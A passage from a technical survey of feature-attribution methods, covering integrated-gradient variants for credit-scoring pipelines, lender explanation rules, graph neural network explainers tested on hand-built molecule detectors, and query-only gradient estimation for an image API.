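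The last axiom rules out the Shapley value, which depends on the model's scores for mixtures that are not on the straight line, such as a person with the applicant's income and the baseline's debt ratio. Someone who thinks the model's response to such a person matters has no reason to accept the axiom, and the proof does not justify it.

Merrill and colleagues call GIG's results objective because the function and the two inputs fully determine them, whereas a Shapley value depends on how one defines an absent feature. This is fair, but GIG also depends on the choice of a straight path. Merrill and colleagues also reject SHAP on the grounds that it assumes independent features. That objection is serious if the aim is to estimate conditional averages, but weak against interventional values, which Janzing and colleagues defend as the right quantity even when features are correlated.

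### Tests and limits of GIG

The main demonstration uses forest-cover data, from which models predict the type of trees on a plot of land using features such as elevation and soil. Merrill and colleagues trained an ensemble of 100 randomised trees and a neural network, converted their outputs to ranks, and combined them with a linear model or a second network. GIG produced attributions for every version. Converting the first network's output to a rank moved vertical distance to water from ninth to fifth among the features. Distance to the nearest road came first in both combined models that used ranks, but not in the tree ensemble or the network on its own.

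These results show that the method runs on mixed pipelines and that the combining steps change the explanation. The experiment could not establish whether the attributions are accurate, because it had no correct answers to compare them with and did not test faithfulness. On a small artificial task, GIG gave almost no credit to a column of pure noise and all the credit to a column that copied the label, but most reasonable methods would probably pass that test. ZestFinance also had a commercial interest in the result, since its staff had filed patent applications on explaining mixed models.

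GIG requires the user to know every threshold, so a lender that buys a score from another company cannot apply it to the whole pipeline. Each threshold must also involve a single original feature. When a boundary depends on several features at once, different ways of smoothing the jump give different credits, and the proof does not cover that case. This excludes pipelines in which a network feeds a tree model, because the trees apply thresholds to the network's output. GIG can explain an applicant's rank, but not the final decision to approve everyone above a rank of 0.7, because that cut-off depends on all the features together.

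### Softening the step or faking its derivative

Another repair is to replace each hard step with a ramp and run ordinary IG. In the loan score, the income step could become a ramp that rises from 0 to 1 as income goes from 45 to 55. The debt step could become a ramp that rises from 0 to 1 as the debt ratio falls from 0.35 to 0.25. IG then attributes about 0.64 to income and about 0.16 to the debt ratio. The sum is still 0.8, because neither the applicant nor the baseline is on a ramp.

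The split depends on the width of the ramps. As the ramps get narrower, the attributions approach GIG's 0.6 and 0.2. Merrill and colleagues motivate their method as a limit of this kind. But very narrow ramps are hard to integrate numerically. An income ramp 0.1 wide takes up half a per cent of the path, so a sum with 50 evenly spaced points would usually miss it. Wide ramps change the model. An applicant with an income of 52 has passed the real threshold but would receive only 70 per cent of the jump in the relaxed version, so IG would explain a different score from the one the lender issued.

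The straight-through estimator runs the hard step on the forward pass, so the score is unchanged, and uses the derivative of a smooth function on the backward pass. Engineers use it mainly to train networks with rounded weights, as Yang and Aamodt (2025) explain in *Improving the Straight-Through Estimator with Zeroth-Order Information*. Rounding has a zero derivative, so the weights would never change without a substitute. The most common substitute is the derivative of the identity function, which is 1.

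The identity is a reasonable substitute for rounding, because a rounded number stays close to the original, but not for a yes-or-no threshold. In the first term of the loan score, it would treat each extra thousand of income as worth the full 0.4 points, and IG would credit income with 8 points. The slope of the ramp is a better substitute. With hard thresholds on the forward pass and ramp slopes on the backward pass, IG gives income 0.63 and the debt ratio 0.20. These add up to 0.83 instead of the 0.80 that completeness requires, because no single function has these slopes as its gradient.

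Yang and Aamodt say the estimator works in practice but is poorly justified in theory and sometimes points in the wrong direction. They correct it by also measuring how the training error changes when the weights move slightly, which improved the accuracy of small image transformers by 1 to 8 per cent. The estimator's success in training is weak evidence that it would explain a loan decision well, because later training steps can make up for a bad one, whereas an attribution has no later steps to correct it.

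### Passing credit back through linked models

GIG and both of these repairs require access to the whole pipeline. A bank often doesn't have it, because its model uses a credit score or fraud score from a company that keeps its own model secret. *Explaining a series of models by propagating Shapley values* (Chen, Lundberg and Lee, 2022) proposes G-DeepSHAP for this situation. The method works backwards from the output, explaining one model at a time and passing the attribution back to the model before it.

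Suppose a purchased score $s$ feeds the bank's model. The bank calculates the credit $\psi_s$ that the score deserves in its own model. The company that supplies the score calculates $\phi_i$, the contribution of feature $i$ to the difference between the applicant's score $s^e$ and the baseline's score $s^b$. The feature's final credit from this score is

$$a_i = \phi_i \, \frac{\psi_s}{s^e - s^b}$$

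The fraction acts as an average slope and replaces the derivative in the chain rule. Each model can use whichever method suits it. Trees can use TreeSHAP, linear models can use exact Shapley values, and neural networks can use DeepLIFT, an older method based on the same kind of average slope. If each step satisfies completeness, so does the result. With several baselines, the method repeats the calculation for each and averages the results.

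Suppose a credit bureau owns the trees in the loan example, while the bank owns the smooth term and the conversion to a rank. The rank rises by 0.65 between baseline and applicant, while the tree score rises by 0.6 and the smooth term by 0.2. The bank divides the 0.65 in proportion to those last two changes, assigning 0.4875 to the tree score and 0.1625 to the smooth term, and sends the 0.4875 to the bureau. TreeSHAP attributes five sixths of the change in the tree score to income, so the bureau returns 0.406 for income and 0.081 for the debt ratio. The bank adds its own 0.1625 to income, for a total of 0.569. The two companies have to agree on the baseline applicants, but neither has to reveal its model.

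The exact Shapley values for the rank are 0.60 and 0.05, so G-DeepSHAP overstates the debt ratio's contribution by more than 60 per cent. It uses the average slope of the rank curve, but the debt ratio affects the rank only on the curve's flatter upper part. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this kind of bias and accept it for the sake of speed. The method is exact when every model in the series is linear.

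The error can be much larger when the bank's model is made of trees. Suppose income raises a purchased score by 0.30 and debt lowers it by 0.29, so the score goes from 0.495 to 0.505. If the bank's tree adds 0.4 points for scores above 0.5, the average slope is 0.4 divided by 0.01, or 40. G-DeepSHAP then gives income 12 points and debt −11.6. The exact Shapley values are 0.4 and 0, since debt never changes which side of the threshold the score is on. If both people had the same purchased score, the method would give income and debt zero credit, hiding their opposing effects.

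A finer rule reduces this problem by keeping positive and negative contributions separate when explaining the next step. In this example it would return the exact values. Chen, Lundberg and Lee (2019), in *Explaining Models by Propagating Shapley Values*, tested a version of this rule on a simple ReLU function, and it came much closer to the exact Shapley values than the average slope did. But their test of a network feeding a tree model used the average slope.

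The lending experiment in the 2022 paper used a dataset on home-equity credit lines. Chen and colleagues divided its features among a simulated fraud score made of boosted trees, a simulated credit score made by a neural network, and a bank model made of boosted trees that used both scores. The bank model was only moderately accurate, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.681. Chen and colleagues explained its predictions for 1,000 applicants using 100 baselines, then tested the feature rankings by replacing the top five features with baseline values. G-DeepSHAP's rankings did much better than LIME's and about as well as those from KernelSHAP and IME, two sampling methods that took several orders of magnitude longer.

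Explaining the bank's model alone showed only that the fraud and credit scores mattered a lot. G-DeepSHAP traced the fraud score largely to the age of the applicant's oldest account and the credit score to the time since the last missed payment. Oddly, a short time since a missed payment counted in an applicant's favour. The data may use a low code for people with no missed payments, in which case the attribution reflects that code rather than recent lateness.

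G-DeepSHAP also did well on a model that recognised handwritten zeros by feeding the output of a convolutional network into boosted trees. In a deletion test, it beat KernelSHAP and LIME and roughly matched IME with much less computation. Such tests mostly check whether a method ranks the most important features near the top, so they could miss an error in size like the one for the debt ratio above. The lending experiment also did not involve separate companies, because the researchers trained all three models themselves. Chen and colleagues suggest exact methods or interpretable models for high-stakes decisions, but note that neither is feasible when several companies keep their credit models private.

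### What US lenders have to explain

The US Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires lenders to give rejected applicants the principal reasons for the decision, or to tell them that they can ask for the reasons. Regulation B, which implements the act, requires the reasons to be specific. A lender cannot simply reply that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score, according to the regulation as quoted in BankersOnline's *Reg B Adverse Action*.

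The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which issues the regulation, gives more detail in its official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*. The reasons must describe factors that the lender actually scored, and listing more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant. The lender doesn't have to explain how a factor counted against the applicant. If an automatic rule, such as one against recent bankruptcy, caused the rejection, the lender must name the factor that triggered it.

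The commentary describes two acceptable methods for choosing the reasons but does not require either. The lender can find the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average for people who only just passed, or below the average for all applicants. In attribution terms, these averages are two choices of baseline. Both methods are easy to apply to a scorecard that gives separate points for each factor. When factors interact, as income and debt do in the loan example, a factor has no separate score, and GIG and the Shapley value can rank the reasons differently. The commentary also allows other methods that produce substantially similar results, but it does not explain how to judge similarity for a model with interactions.

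A second law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, applies when a lender relies on outside information. The lender must identify the company that supplied a consumer report, as PYMNTS's *Fed's AI Warning Puts Banks' Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026) notes. According to the CFPB, the lender must also disclose any credit score it used and usually up to four key factors behind that score. Listing those factors does not replace giving the reasons for the lender's own decision.

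These duties remain in force, although the CFPB withdrew two circulars on rejection notices in May 2025 (*Withdrawn Guidance*). According to America's Credit Unions' *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?*, the CFPB's position in the circulars was that lenders must give accurate reasons even when they use a complex algorithm they do not understand. Amendments to Regulation B took effect in July 2026, but the three main changes listed in Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* concern discrimination claims, the discouragement of applicants and special lending programmes, not the duty to give reasons.

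*What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026) reports that from 1 January 2027 Colorado will also require banks to disclose their use of AI, show customers all the data the AI used to deny a loan, and let them correct mistakes.

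## A graph neural network that detects chemical groups

Unlike the trees in a lending score, a graph neural network has a useful gradient, but that gradient describes molecules with fractional atoms and bonds, which do not exist. Chemists use these networks to predict properties such as toxicity from a molecule's structure, and they want to know which atoms a prediction depends on. Networks that detect small chemical groups are a good test case because researchers can set the weights by hand, so they know exactly what each network computes.

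### Message passing on a molecule

A graph neural network treats a molecule as a graph, with atoms as nodes and bonds as edges. *Neural Message Passing for Quantum Chemistry* (Gilmer, Schoenholz and colleagues, 2017) brought several earlier networks for molecules into one framework, named message passing. Each atom starts with a list of numbers that encodes its element and other properties. In each layer, every atom receives a message from each neighbour, and the network combines these messages into a new list for the atom. After three layers, an atom's list can depend on atoms up to three bonds away. A final step, the readout, turns all the atoms' lists into one prediction.

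Matuszek, Zieliński and colleagues (2026), in *WOMBAT*, built a simple example, a one-layer network that detects formyl groups. A formyl group is a carbon atom with one hydrogen, a double bond to oxygen and a single bond to some other atom. The message from atom $u$ to atom $v$ is a product of three factors:

$$m_{uv} = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_u W_{\text{from}}) \odot \mathrm{ReLU}(x_v W_{\text{to}}) \odot \mathrm{ReLU}(e_{uv} W_e)$$

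Here $x_u$ and $x_v$ describe the two atoms, $e_{uv}$ describes the bond, and $\odot$ multiplies matching entries. If the sender, the receiver or the bond is of the wrong kind, the message is 0. Each atom adds up its messages, adds a constant $b$, and applies another ReLU:

$$z_v = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(b + \sum_{u} m_{uv}\Big)$$

The formyl network computes two numbers for every atom, the oxygen test and the neighbour test. The oxygen test is positive for a carbon with one hydrogen and a double bond to oxygen. The neighbour test is positive for a carbon with one hydrogen and a single bond to another atom. The readout returns 1 if any atom passes both tests. In acetaldehyde, CH₃–CH=O, the middle carbon passes both because it receives one message from the oxygen and another from the CH₃ carbon, so the output is 1. In acetone, the carbon next to the oxygen has no hydrogen, so it fails both tests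 and the output is 0.

### Bonds with weights between 0 and 1

Every step in this calculation passes derivatives on, so backpropagation gives a gradient with respect to the atoms' properties. To get one for the bonds as well, we can multiply every message that crosses a bond $e$ by a weight $\omega_e$, which is 1 if the bond is present and 0 if it is absent. With this relaxation, the output has a derivative with respect to each bond. He, Rafiey and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining GNN Explanations with Edge Gradients*, compare this edge gradient with occlusion, which deletes the bond:

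$$g_e = \frac{\partial f}{\partial \omega_e}\bigg|_{\omega_e = 1}, \qquad o_e = f(\text{all bonds}) - f(\text{all bonds except } e)$$

The edge gradient estimates how the prediction changes when a bond is weakened slightly, while occlusion measures the change when the bond is removed. Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *Explainability in Graph Neural Networks*, warn that weights strictly between 0 and 1 can introduce new meaning or noise into the graph, a problem known as introduced evidence.

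Two simple rules show when the edge gradient and occlusion agree. Suppose the output depends on two bonds with weights $a$ and $b$. If both bonds are required, the output could be $\max(0, a + b - 1)$. If either bond is enough, it could be $\min(1, a + b)$. The real molecule has both bonds, so both weights are 1 and either rule gives an output of 1.

| | Both bonds needed | Either bond suffices |
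|---|---|---|
| Gradient at (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (0, 0) |
| Output after deleting one bond | 0 | 1 |
| Output after deleting both bonds | 0 | 0 |
| IG from a molecule without these bonds | ½ each | ½ each |

When the network requires both bonds, weakening either one lowers the output at a rate of 1, and deleting either one lowers it by 1. The edge gradient and occlusion therefore both give each bond a score of 1. Under each method, the two bonds' scores add up to 2, although the output rose by only 1.

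When either bond suffices, the output saturates once $a + b$ reaches 1, so the gradient at the real molecule is 0. Occlusion also scores each bond 0, because the other bond is enough to maintain the output. IG gives each bond ½, because the output rises over the first half of its path. When the network needs both bonds, the output rises over the second half instead, and IG again gives each bond ½. IG scores therefore don't show whether the molecule could lose one bond and keep its prediction.

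IG also depends on the network's output when bond weights are fractional. The functions $ab$ and $ab^2$ agree for every real molecule, because both are 1 if both bonds are present and 0 otherwise. IG gives each bond ½ for $ab$, but gives the first bond ⅓ and the second ⅔ for $ab^2$. Shapley values use only the four combinations of present and absent bonds, so each bond gets ½ for both functions. A square like this can arise when a signal crosses the same bond in two layers. Even a network with only linear layers can depend non-linearly on its bond weights, as He and colleagues note.

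### Explainers designed for graphs

*GNNExplainer*, one of the earliest methods designed for these networks, learns a weight for every bond. The paper that introduced it, *GNNExplainer* (2019), presents it as a way to find the parts of a graph that matter most for a prediction. In the form that He and colleagues describe, it looks for the set of weights $\Omega$ that minimises

$$\mathrm{CE}\big(\hat{y}, f(\Omega)\big) + \alpha \sum_e \omega_e + \beta H(\Omega)$$

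The first term is a cross-entropy, which is small if the weighted molecule still gets the original prediction $\hat{y}$. The second term penalises keeping many bonds, and $H$ penalises weights near ½, so most weights end up close to 0 or 1.

GNNExplainer adjusts its weights by gradient descent, so it needs derivatives just as saliency does and won't work with query access alone. Surveys usually class it as a perturbation method, though, because it changes the graph and observes the output.

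The method can go wrong on both two-bond rules. If either bond is enough, the penalties favour keeping one and dropping the other, but nothing in the model determines which. If the network requires both bonds and both weights start below ½, the output stays at 0 when the weights change slightly, so the prediction contributes no gradient for updating them.

PGExplainer, from *Parameterized Explainer for Graph Neural Network* (2020), trains one small neural network to choose bonds for many molecules, which makes each new explanation fast. The small network takes the final-layer numbers of the two atoms that a bond joins and returns a score $s$. As *Explainability in subgraphs-enhanced Graph Neural Networks* (2022) describes, PGExplainer then draws a random number $u$ between 0 and 1 and sets the bond's weight to

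$$\omega = \sigma\!\left(\frac{s + \log u - \log(1 - u)}{\tau}\right)$$

where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function. With $s = 2$, the weight exceeds ½ in 88 per cent of draws. A small $\tau$ pushes most weights close to 0 or 1, yet the weight still has a derivative with respect to $s$, so the small network can learn by gradient descent.

According to *Probing GNN Explainers* (2021), PGExplainer assumes it can select each bond independently. This makes it hard to express a rule such as "keep one of these two bonds". If the method keeps each bond with probability ½, a quarter of the draws contain neither.

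SubgraphX works without derivatives. *On Explainability of Graph Neural Networks via Subgraph Explorations* (2021) introduced it to find an important group of atoms directly, instead of scoring bonds one by one. SubgraphX removes atoms step by step, choosing what to remove with Monte Carlo tree search, which spends more time on promising sequences of removals. It scores each remaining group with an approximate Shapley value. *Explainability in Graph Neural Networks* (2022), a later survey, points out that this takes a lot of computation because the search tree grows exponentially with the size of the graph.

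### When GNNExplainer follows the sign of the gradient

GNNExplainer sometimes reduces to a much simpler rule, as He and colleagues prove. For a network with one linear layer, GNNExplainer's ideal explanation consists of exactly the edges that contribute positively to the prediction. For deeper networks, they consider one edge at a time and show that its best weight is 1 if the edge gradient is positive for every weight between 0 and 1, and 0 if the gradient is negative throughout that range.

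They tested this on a graph of 2,000 nodes, of which ten were red, ten were blue and the rest were grey. A one-layer network predicted whether a node had more red or more blue neighbours. GNNExplainer's weights were almost identical (cosine similarity 0.998) to those from a rule that keeps every edge with a positive gradient. For a node with mostly red neighbours, it gave zero weight to grey neighbours, which are irrelevant, and also to blue ones, which count against the prediction. To recover this opposing evidence, He and colleagues ran GNNExplainer again with the opposite class as its target. On a different task with a four-layer network, the similarity to the simple rule fell to 0.85.

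The proof for deeper networks requires that the gradient keep its sign as the weight changes. When He and colleagues lowered the weights from 1 to 0, only a small percentage of edge gradients changed sign in node classification, but almost all did in graph classification, which included two molecular datasets. GNNExplainer's weights still resembled the simple rule on those tasks, but the proof does not guarantee this for molecules.

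If each bond in a linear network has a separate weight in every layer, the output is linear in each weight, so the edge gradient equals the change in output from deleting that bond in that layer. The two-bond rules break this equality because they contain a threshold.

### Fourteen networks with known rules

If an explainer highlights an unexpected atom, either the explainer has failed or the network really uses that atom. Matuszek and colleagues removed this ambiguity by setting all the weights by hand. They built 14 networks of up to seven layers, each of which detects one chemical group. They tested each network on molecules that contained its group and on more than five million that did not, including many that looked similar to the group, and found no mistakes. None of the groups contains a ring, because standard message passing cannot recognise some ring structures.

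The correct explanation consists of the atoms in every copy of the group. To see how the final step affects the explainers, Matuszek and colleagues gave each network two alternative readouts. If $p_v$ is the product of the test results at atom $v$, the readouts are

$$r_1 = \max_v p_v, \qquad r_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(1 - \prod_v \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - p_v)\Big)$$

Both readouts are positive only if some atom passes all the tests. The max readout $r_1$ can exceed 1, while the capped readout $r_2$ is always 0 or 1 for a real molecule.

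The table shows the average area under the ROC curve (AUROC) for molecules that contain the group. AUROC is the probability that an atom in the group gets a higher score than an atom outside it. A method that gives every atom the same score gets 0.5.

| Explainer | Max readout | Capped readout |
|---|---|---|
| Saliency | 0.972 | 0.500 |
| Gradient times input | 0.971 | 0.500 |
| IG | 0.971 | 0.999 |
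| Shapley values from sampling | 0.987 | 0.989 |
| SubgraphX | 0.899 | 0.894 |
| GNNExplainer | 0.534 | 0.536 |
| PGExplainer | 0.536 | 0.536 |

Saliency is nearly perfect with the max readout and useless with the capped readout, although both lead to the same classifications. With one copy of the group, the capped readout equals $\min(1, p)$, so the real molecule is at or beyond saturation and software returns a gradient of 0. The max readout has a gradient, but it reaches only one copy of the group, so if a molecule contains two copies, the atoms in the other get no credit.

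IG does better with the capped readout because $p$ is below 1 along most of the path, where every copy can influence the output. For 11 of the 14 groups, IG ranked the atoms perfectly in every tested molecule. Sampled Shapley values were close on average but gave a perfect ranking less often. For the largest group, they ranked all the atoms correctly in only 3 of 22 molecules, and taking more samples helped.

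GNNExplainer and PGExplainer succeeded only on the formyl group and scored exactly 0.5 on the other 13. For another of the simplest groups, Matuszek and colleagues tried 50,000 combinations of GNNExplainer settings on a single molecule, and none gave the right explanation. They suspected the networks' sharp thresholds caused the failures, but replacing the products with minimums did not help. Flat regions like the one in the "both bonds needed" rule could partly explain the failures.

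PGExplainer's failure is easier to explain. It scores a bond using only the final-layer numbers of the two atoms it joins. By that layer, these networks have concentrated the evidence in a few atoms, and most others have only zeros. A bond inside the group and one outside it may therefore both join atoms with only zeros, and PGExplainer must then give them the same score. Training was also unreliable. With the best settings from a search on one simple group, only one of seven runs succeeded.

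Even on the formyl group, PGExplainer learned the shortcut of checking only for oxygen, because almost every carbon that passes the oxygen test also passes the neighbour test. It therefore highlights formyl anions, which have the oxygen but no other neighbour, although the network correctly ignores them.

### Why IG credits an irrelevant carbon

IG did worst on a group that contains a nitrogen atom with three carbon neighbours, ranking the atoms imperfectly in 173 of 1,137 molecules (about 15 per cent). In the failure that Matuszek and colleagues analyse, the nitrogen has a fourth carbon neighbour outside the group, and IG gives this carbon a higher score than some atoms inside the group.

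The network counts carbons using thresholds, and it needs separate calculations for nitrogens with three and four carbon neighbours to avoid false alarms. One calculation detects the group when the fourth carbon is present, and the other detects it when that carbon is absent. The output is 1 in both cases, so whether the fourth carbon is present doesn't affect the prediction. But the output can fall to 0 if the fourth carbon is only partly present.

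IG passes through such molecules because it scales all the atoms and bonds by the same factor $\alpha$. Each message is a product of three factors, so it shrinks to $\alpha^3$, and the test for four carbons returns

$$\max(0,\, 4\alpha^3 - 3)$$

This is 0 until $\alpha$ reaches about 0.91. At 0.97 it is 0.65, and all four carbons contribute to it equally, including the irrelevant one. The later layers respond only near the end of the path, so the gradient for the irrelevant carbon rises suddenly when $\alpha$ is about 0.96 and peaks near 0.98. IG adds up this spike and assigns the carbon a positive contribution.

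The all-zero baseline isn't the cause here, because an atom whose features are all 0 can neither send nor receive messages in these networks, so the baseline correctly represents the atom's absence. The calculation is also correct. IG accurately measures how the network responds to fractional atoms, which is not what a chemist wants to know.

Matuszek and colleagues used this finding to build a second formyl network for which IG gives misleading scores. It has six layers instead of one, and four of them only copy the test results forward. Each copy requires a message from a neighbouring atom. In a real molecule, every atom with a neighbour receives one, so the extra layers leave the predictions unchanged. On IG's path, however, the neighbours are fractional and affect the strength of the copied signal, so they get credit. This is the same effect as with $ab$ and $ab^2$, but in a working classifier.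 IG ranked the atoms perfectly for all the tested molecules with the original network but for only 7.6 per cent with the new one.

Other changes to the formyl network had similar effects on PGExplainer. PGExplainer's rankings were always perfect on one version of the network, but on another they were perfect for only 5 per cent of molecules. Knowing what a network detects is therefore not enough to predict whether an explainer will work on it.

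These networks could still be a special case because of their custom message formula, so Matuszek and colleagues also built a network with GINEConv, a widely used type of layer that adds its inputs instead of multiplying them. This network checks whether a molecule contains both fluorine bonded to another atom and oxygen with a double bond to carbon. Saliency scored 0.79, while IG and GNNExplainer both scored 0.71. Saliency ranked the atoms perfectly in three of 9,999 molecules, and the other two methods did so in none.

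Part of the reason is that the network represents oxygen as a row of zeros, the same as a missing atom. The baseline and the real oxygen are therefore identical, so IG assigns the oxygen an attribution of zero. Fluorine's neighbour also matters only because it is present to receive a message, whatever its element, so derivatives with respect to its properties don't capture its role.

Matuszek and colleagues strongly caution against using their benchmark mainly as a leaderboard. It can show that a failure is possible and why it happens, but not how often it happens in trained networks. GNNExplainer's scores, for example, may depend heavily on the unusual messages and thresholds.

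### Results on trained networks

*B-XAIC Dataset* (Proszewska, Danel and Rymarczyk, 2025) provides real molecules for which the task itself determines the relevant atoms. If the task is to detect phosphorus, the correct explanation is the phosphorus atom. *Fragment-Wise Interpretability in Graph Neural Networks via Molecule Decomposition and Contribution Analysis* (Musiał, Zieliński and Danel, 2025) uses this benchmark to test explainers on a trained graph isomorphism network (GIN), a common architecture. The table gives the AUROC for molecules that contain the pattern. Indole is a structure with two fused rings, and PAINS are compounds that often cause false positives in drug screening.

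| Task | IG | Saliency | GNNExplainer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boron | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.53 |
| Phosphorus | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.51 |
| Halogens | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.50 |
| Indole | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.53 |
| PAINS | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.54 |
| Number of rings | 0.36 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Largest ring | 0.34 | 0.55 | 0.50 |

GNNExplainer was again close to chance, so the design of the hand-set networks doesn't fully explain its failure on them. The gradient methods found single atoms easily but struggled with rings, which the hand-set networks do not cover. On the ring-counting task, the GIN classified the molecules almost perfectly, yet IG usually ranked the ring atoms below the others. IG may be misleading there, or the network may count rings using atoms other than those the benchmark marks as correct.

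Luo, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *NICE*, ranked the explainers differently. They trained GINs on eight molecular tasks, four of them from B-XAIC, and scored bonds instead of atoms. Averaged across tasks, PGExplainer had an AUROC of 0.74, GNNExplainer 0.64 and saliency 0.63. On the indole task, saliency scored 0.66, compared with 0.87 in Musiał and colleagues' experiment. The choice between atoms and bonds and the training details evidently matter as much as the choice of explainer.

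Luo and colleagues' method, also called NICE, came first with an average of 0.84. It adds noise to the messages, learns which ones it has to restore to recover the prediction, and adds up gradients along the restoration path, much as IG does. The team did not compare NICE with ordinary IG, so it is hard to tell how much of the gain comes from the noise.

In *Measuring What Matters*, Nerini, Zaffaroni and colleagues (2026) evaluated explanations without comparing them to known correct ones. They generated about two million explanations for ten tasks on single nodes or edges, none of them molecular. For their main measure, they deleted edges in the order of their scores and recorded how often this lowered the output more than deleting them in a random order. Random scores would get roughly 0.5. On node classification, IG scored 0.87, gradient times input 0.86, saliency 0.68 and GNNExplainer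 0.54. PGExplainer and SubgraphX did not meet the study's requirements, which included an open-source licence and the ability to score both edges and features.

Nerini and colleagues recommend gradient times input as the default because it is almost as good as IG and about a hundred times as fast. That is reasonable for networks like the ones they tested, but the capped readout shows that the method can fail completely once an output saturates. Users can detect this failure by checking whether the scores are all close to zero. GNNExplainer learns its weights by differentiating through the model, so Nerini and colleagues are mistaken when they suggest that it does worse because it has no access to the model's internals and relies on random perturbations.

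The best method also depends on how the signal is spread over the graph. Higgins, Laponogov and colleagues (2026), in *Graph neural network explanations reveal a topological signature of disease-associated hubs*, planted signals in artificial biological networks and trained classifiers to detect them. When a single node carried the signal, saliency ranked that node first every time, compared with 90 per cent of the time for GNNExplainer and 70 per cent for IG. When the signal covered a whole pathway of connected nodes, IG placed 72 per cent of its attribution on the right nodes, compared with 50 per cent for GNNExplainer and 46 per cent for saliency.

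### How correct answers and deletion tests mislead

B-XAIC assumes that a trained network uses the atoms that define the task. But a network trained to find formyl groups could learn PGExplainer's shortcut and detect only the oxygen. A faithful explanation would then leave out the neighbouring atom and score lower.

Molecules without the target group cause a similar problem. Benchmarks often require even scores across the atoms of such a molecule. But if a network detects the combination of fluorine and a carbonyl group, fluorine alone moves its output closer to a positive answer. In Matuszek and colleagues' GINEConv network, highlighting that fluorine is faithful but can fail the test. PGExplainer passed every time by giving every atom the same score.

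Deletion tests don't need correct answers, but redundancy causes problems for them. If a molecule contains two copies of the group, deleting one leaves the prediction unchanged, just as deleting one bond does when either suffices. Matuszek and colleagues prove that, for their networks with the capped readout, the full set of correct atoms gets the best possible score on two standard tests. Deleting these atoms lowers the output from 1 to 0, and keeping only these atoms leaves it at 1. But when there are several copies, one whole copy plus a single atom from each of the others scores equally well, because deleting one atom breaks a copy. A method that optimised for small explanations and high scores would therefore pick this odd mixture instead of the full set.

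Deletion can also disturb a trained network for reasons unrelated to the information it removes. Luo and colleagues point out that multiplying a message by a weight below 1 makes it smaller as well as less informative. A weight of ½ cuts the squared length of the message to a quarter, and the effect builds up over the layers. Their alternative mixes the message $m$ with a random vector $\epsilon$ of the same length:

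$$\tilde{m} = \sqrt{\rho}\, m + \sqrt{1 - \rho}\, \epsilon$$

As $\rho$ falls from 1 to 0, the message loses its information but keeps the same squared length on average. To compare the two approaches, Luo and colleagues kept either the correct bonds or the same number of randomly chosen bonds, and disturbed the rest. The table shows how far the prediction fell on their normalised scale.

| Task | Bonds kept | Shrinking the messages | Adding noise |
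|---|---|---|---|
| Number of rings | Correct | 0.57 | 0.02 |
| Number of rings | Random | 0.59 | 0.04 |
| Largest ring | Correct | 0.36 | 0.14 |
| Largest ring | Random | 0.48 | 0.13 |

Luo and colleagues take the smaller drops as evidence that noise is the better way to disturb a network. Noise does keep the network closer to its normal behaviour, but a test of explanations also has to separate good ones from bad ones. With noise, the prediction fell by almost the same amount whether the explanation was correct or random. Shrinking the messages separated correct explanations from random ones on the largest-ring task, but hardly at all on the ring-counting task.

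## An image classifier behind a prediction API

Suppose a company puts VGG-16, the network that scored the photograph of the dog and cat, behind a prediction API. A customer sends a photograph and gets back a probability for each class. The company could compute the gradient with one backward pass, but the customer can only send more photographs and compare the results. One reason for a provider to withhold gradients is that they could let customers copy the model it sells. *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations* (Milli, Schmidt and colleagues, 2019) showed that recovering a model's parameters takes far fewer queries with gradients than with predictions.

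The API also doesn't return the raw class scores. The customer can still calculate the difference between two scores, because it equals the difference between the logs of the corresponding probabilities. Below, $f$ stands for whichever of these outputs the customer wants to explain.

### One pixel value at a time

Finite differences change one input at a time by a small step $r$. The one-sided and central versions are

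$$\frac{f(x + r e_i) - f(x)}{r} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{f(x + r e_i) - f(x - r e_i)}{2r}$$

where $e_i$ changes only input $i$. In Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *MAFT*, an example uses $f(x) = x^2$ at $x = 2$ with a step of 0.001. The one-sided estimate is 4.001, while the true derivative is 4. The central estimate is exactly 4, because the errors on the two sides cancel.

Zhou, Jin and colleagues (2025) prove in *A Zeroth-Order Extra-Gradient Method for Black-Box Constrained Optimization* that the bias of the one-sided version is at most $Lr/2$, where $L$ limits how fast the gradient can change. For smooth functions, the central version's bias shrinks with the square of $r$. Neither version has any variance if the service always gives the same answer for the same image.

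Rounding limits how small the step can be. Ordinary image files store whole numbers from 0 to 255, so the smallest possible step is 1/255 of the range. If the service rounds its probabilities to three decimals, a step that small will usually give an estimate of 0.

A 224 by 224 colour image has 150,528 values. One-sided differences take 150,529 queries, including one for the original image, and central differences take 301,056. At ten queries a second, a single map made with central differences takes more than eight hours.

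### All the pixel values at once

A random-direction estimate changes every value in each query. The customer draws $n$ random patterns $u_j$, whose entries are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, and computes

$$\hat{g} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{j=1}^{n} \frac{f(x + r u_j) - f(x)}{r}\, u_j$$

Each query measures how much the output changes when the image is shifted along one pattern, and the formula credits every pixel value in proportion to its entry in that pattern. Most of the credit from any one query is wrong because the other values changed too, but the errors average out over many patterns.

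On average, the estimate equals the gradient of a smoothed function, which replaces $f(x)$ with the average of $f$ over nearby images. For patterns of a fixed length, Zhou and colleagues' bound on the resulting bias is $Lr$. The variance is the bigger problem. Hübotter, Thill and colleagues (2026), in *An Educated Guess*, calculate it for small steps. They work with a network's weights, but the same algebra applies to its $d$ inputs. For normally distributed patterns,

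$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\hat{g} - g\|^2 = \frac{d + 1}{n}\, \|g\|^2$$

The customer needs about 1.5 million patterns to reduce the squared error to a tenth of the gradient's squared length, which takes five times as many queries as central differences. Random directions therefore save queries only when a rough estimate will do. The formula also implies that the cosine similarity between the estimate and the true gradient is roughly $\sqrt{n/(n + d + 1)}$. Cosine similarity is 1 when two directions match perfectly and about 0 when they are unrelated.

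| Method | Queries | Expected cosine similarity to the gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Central differences | 301,056 | Almost 1 |
| One-sided differences | 150,529 | Almost 1 |
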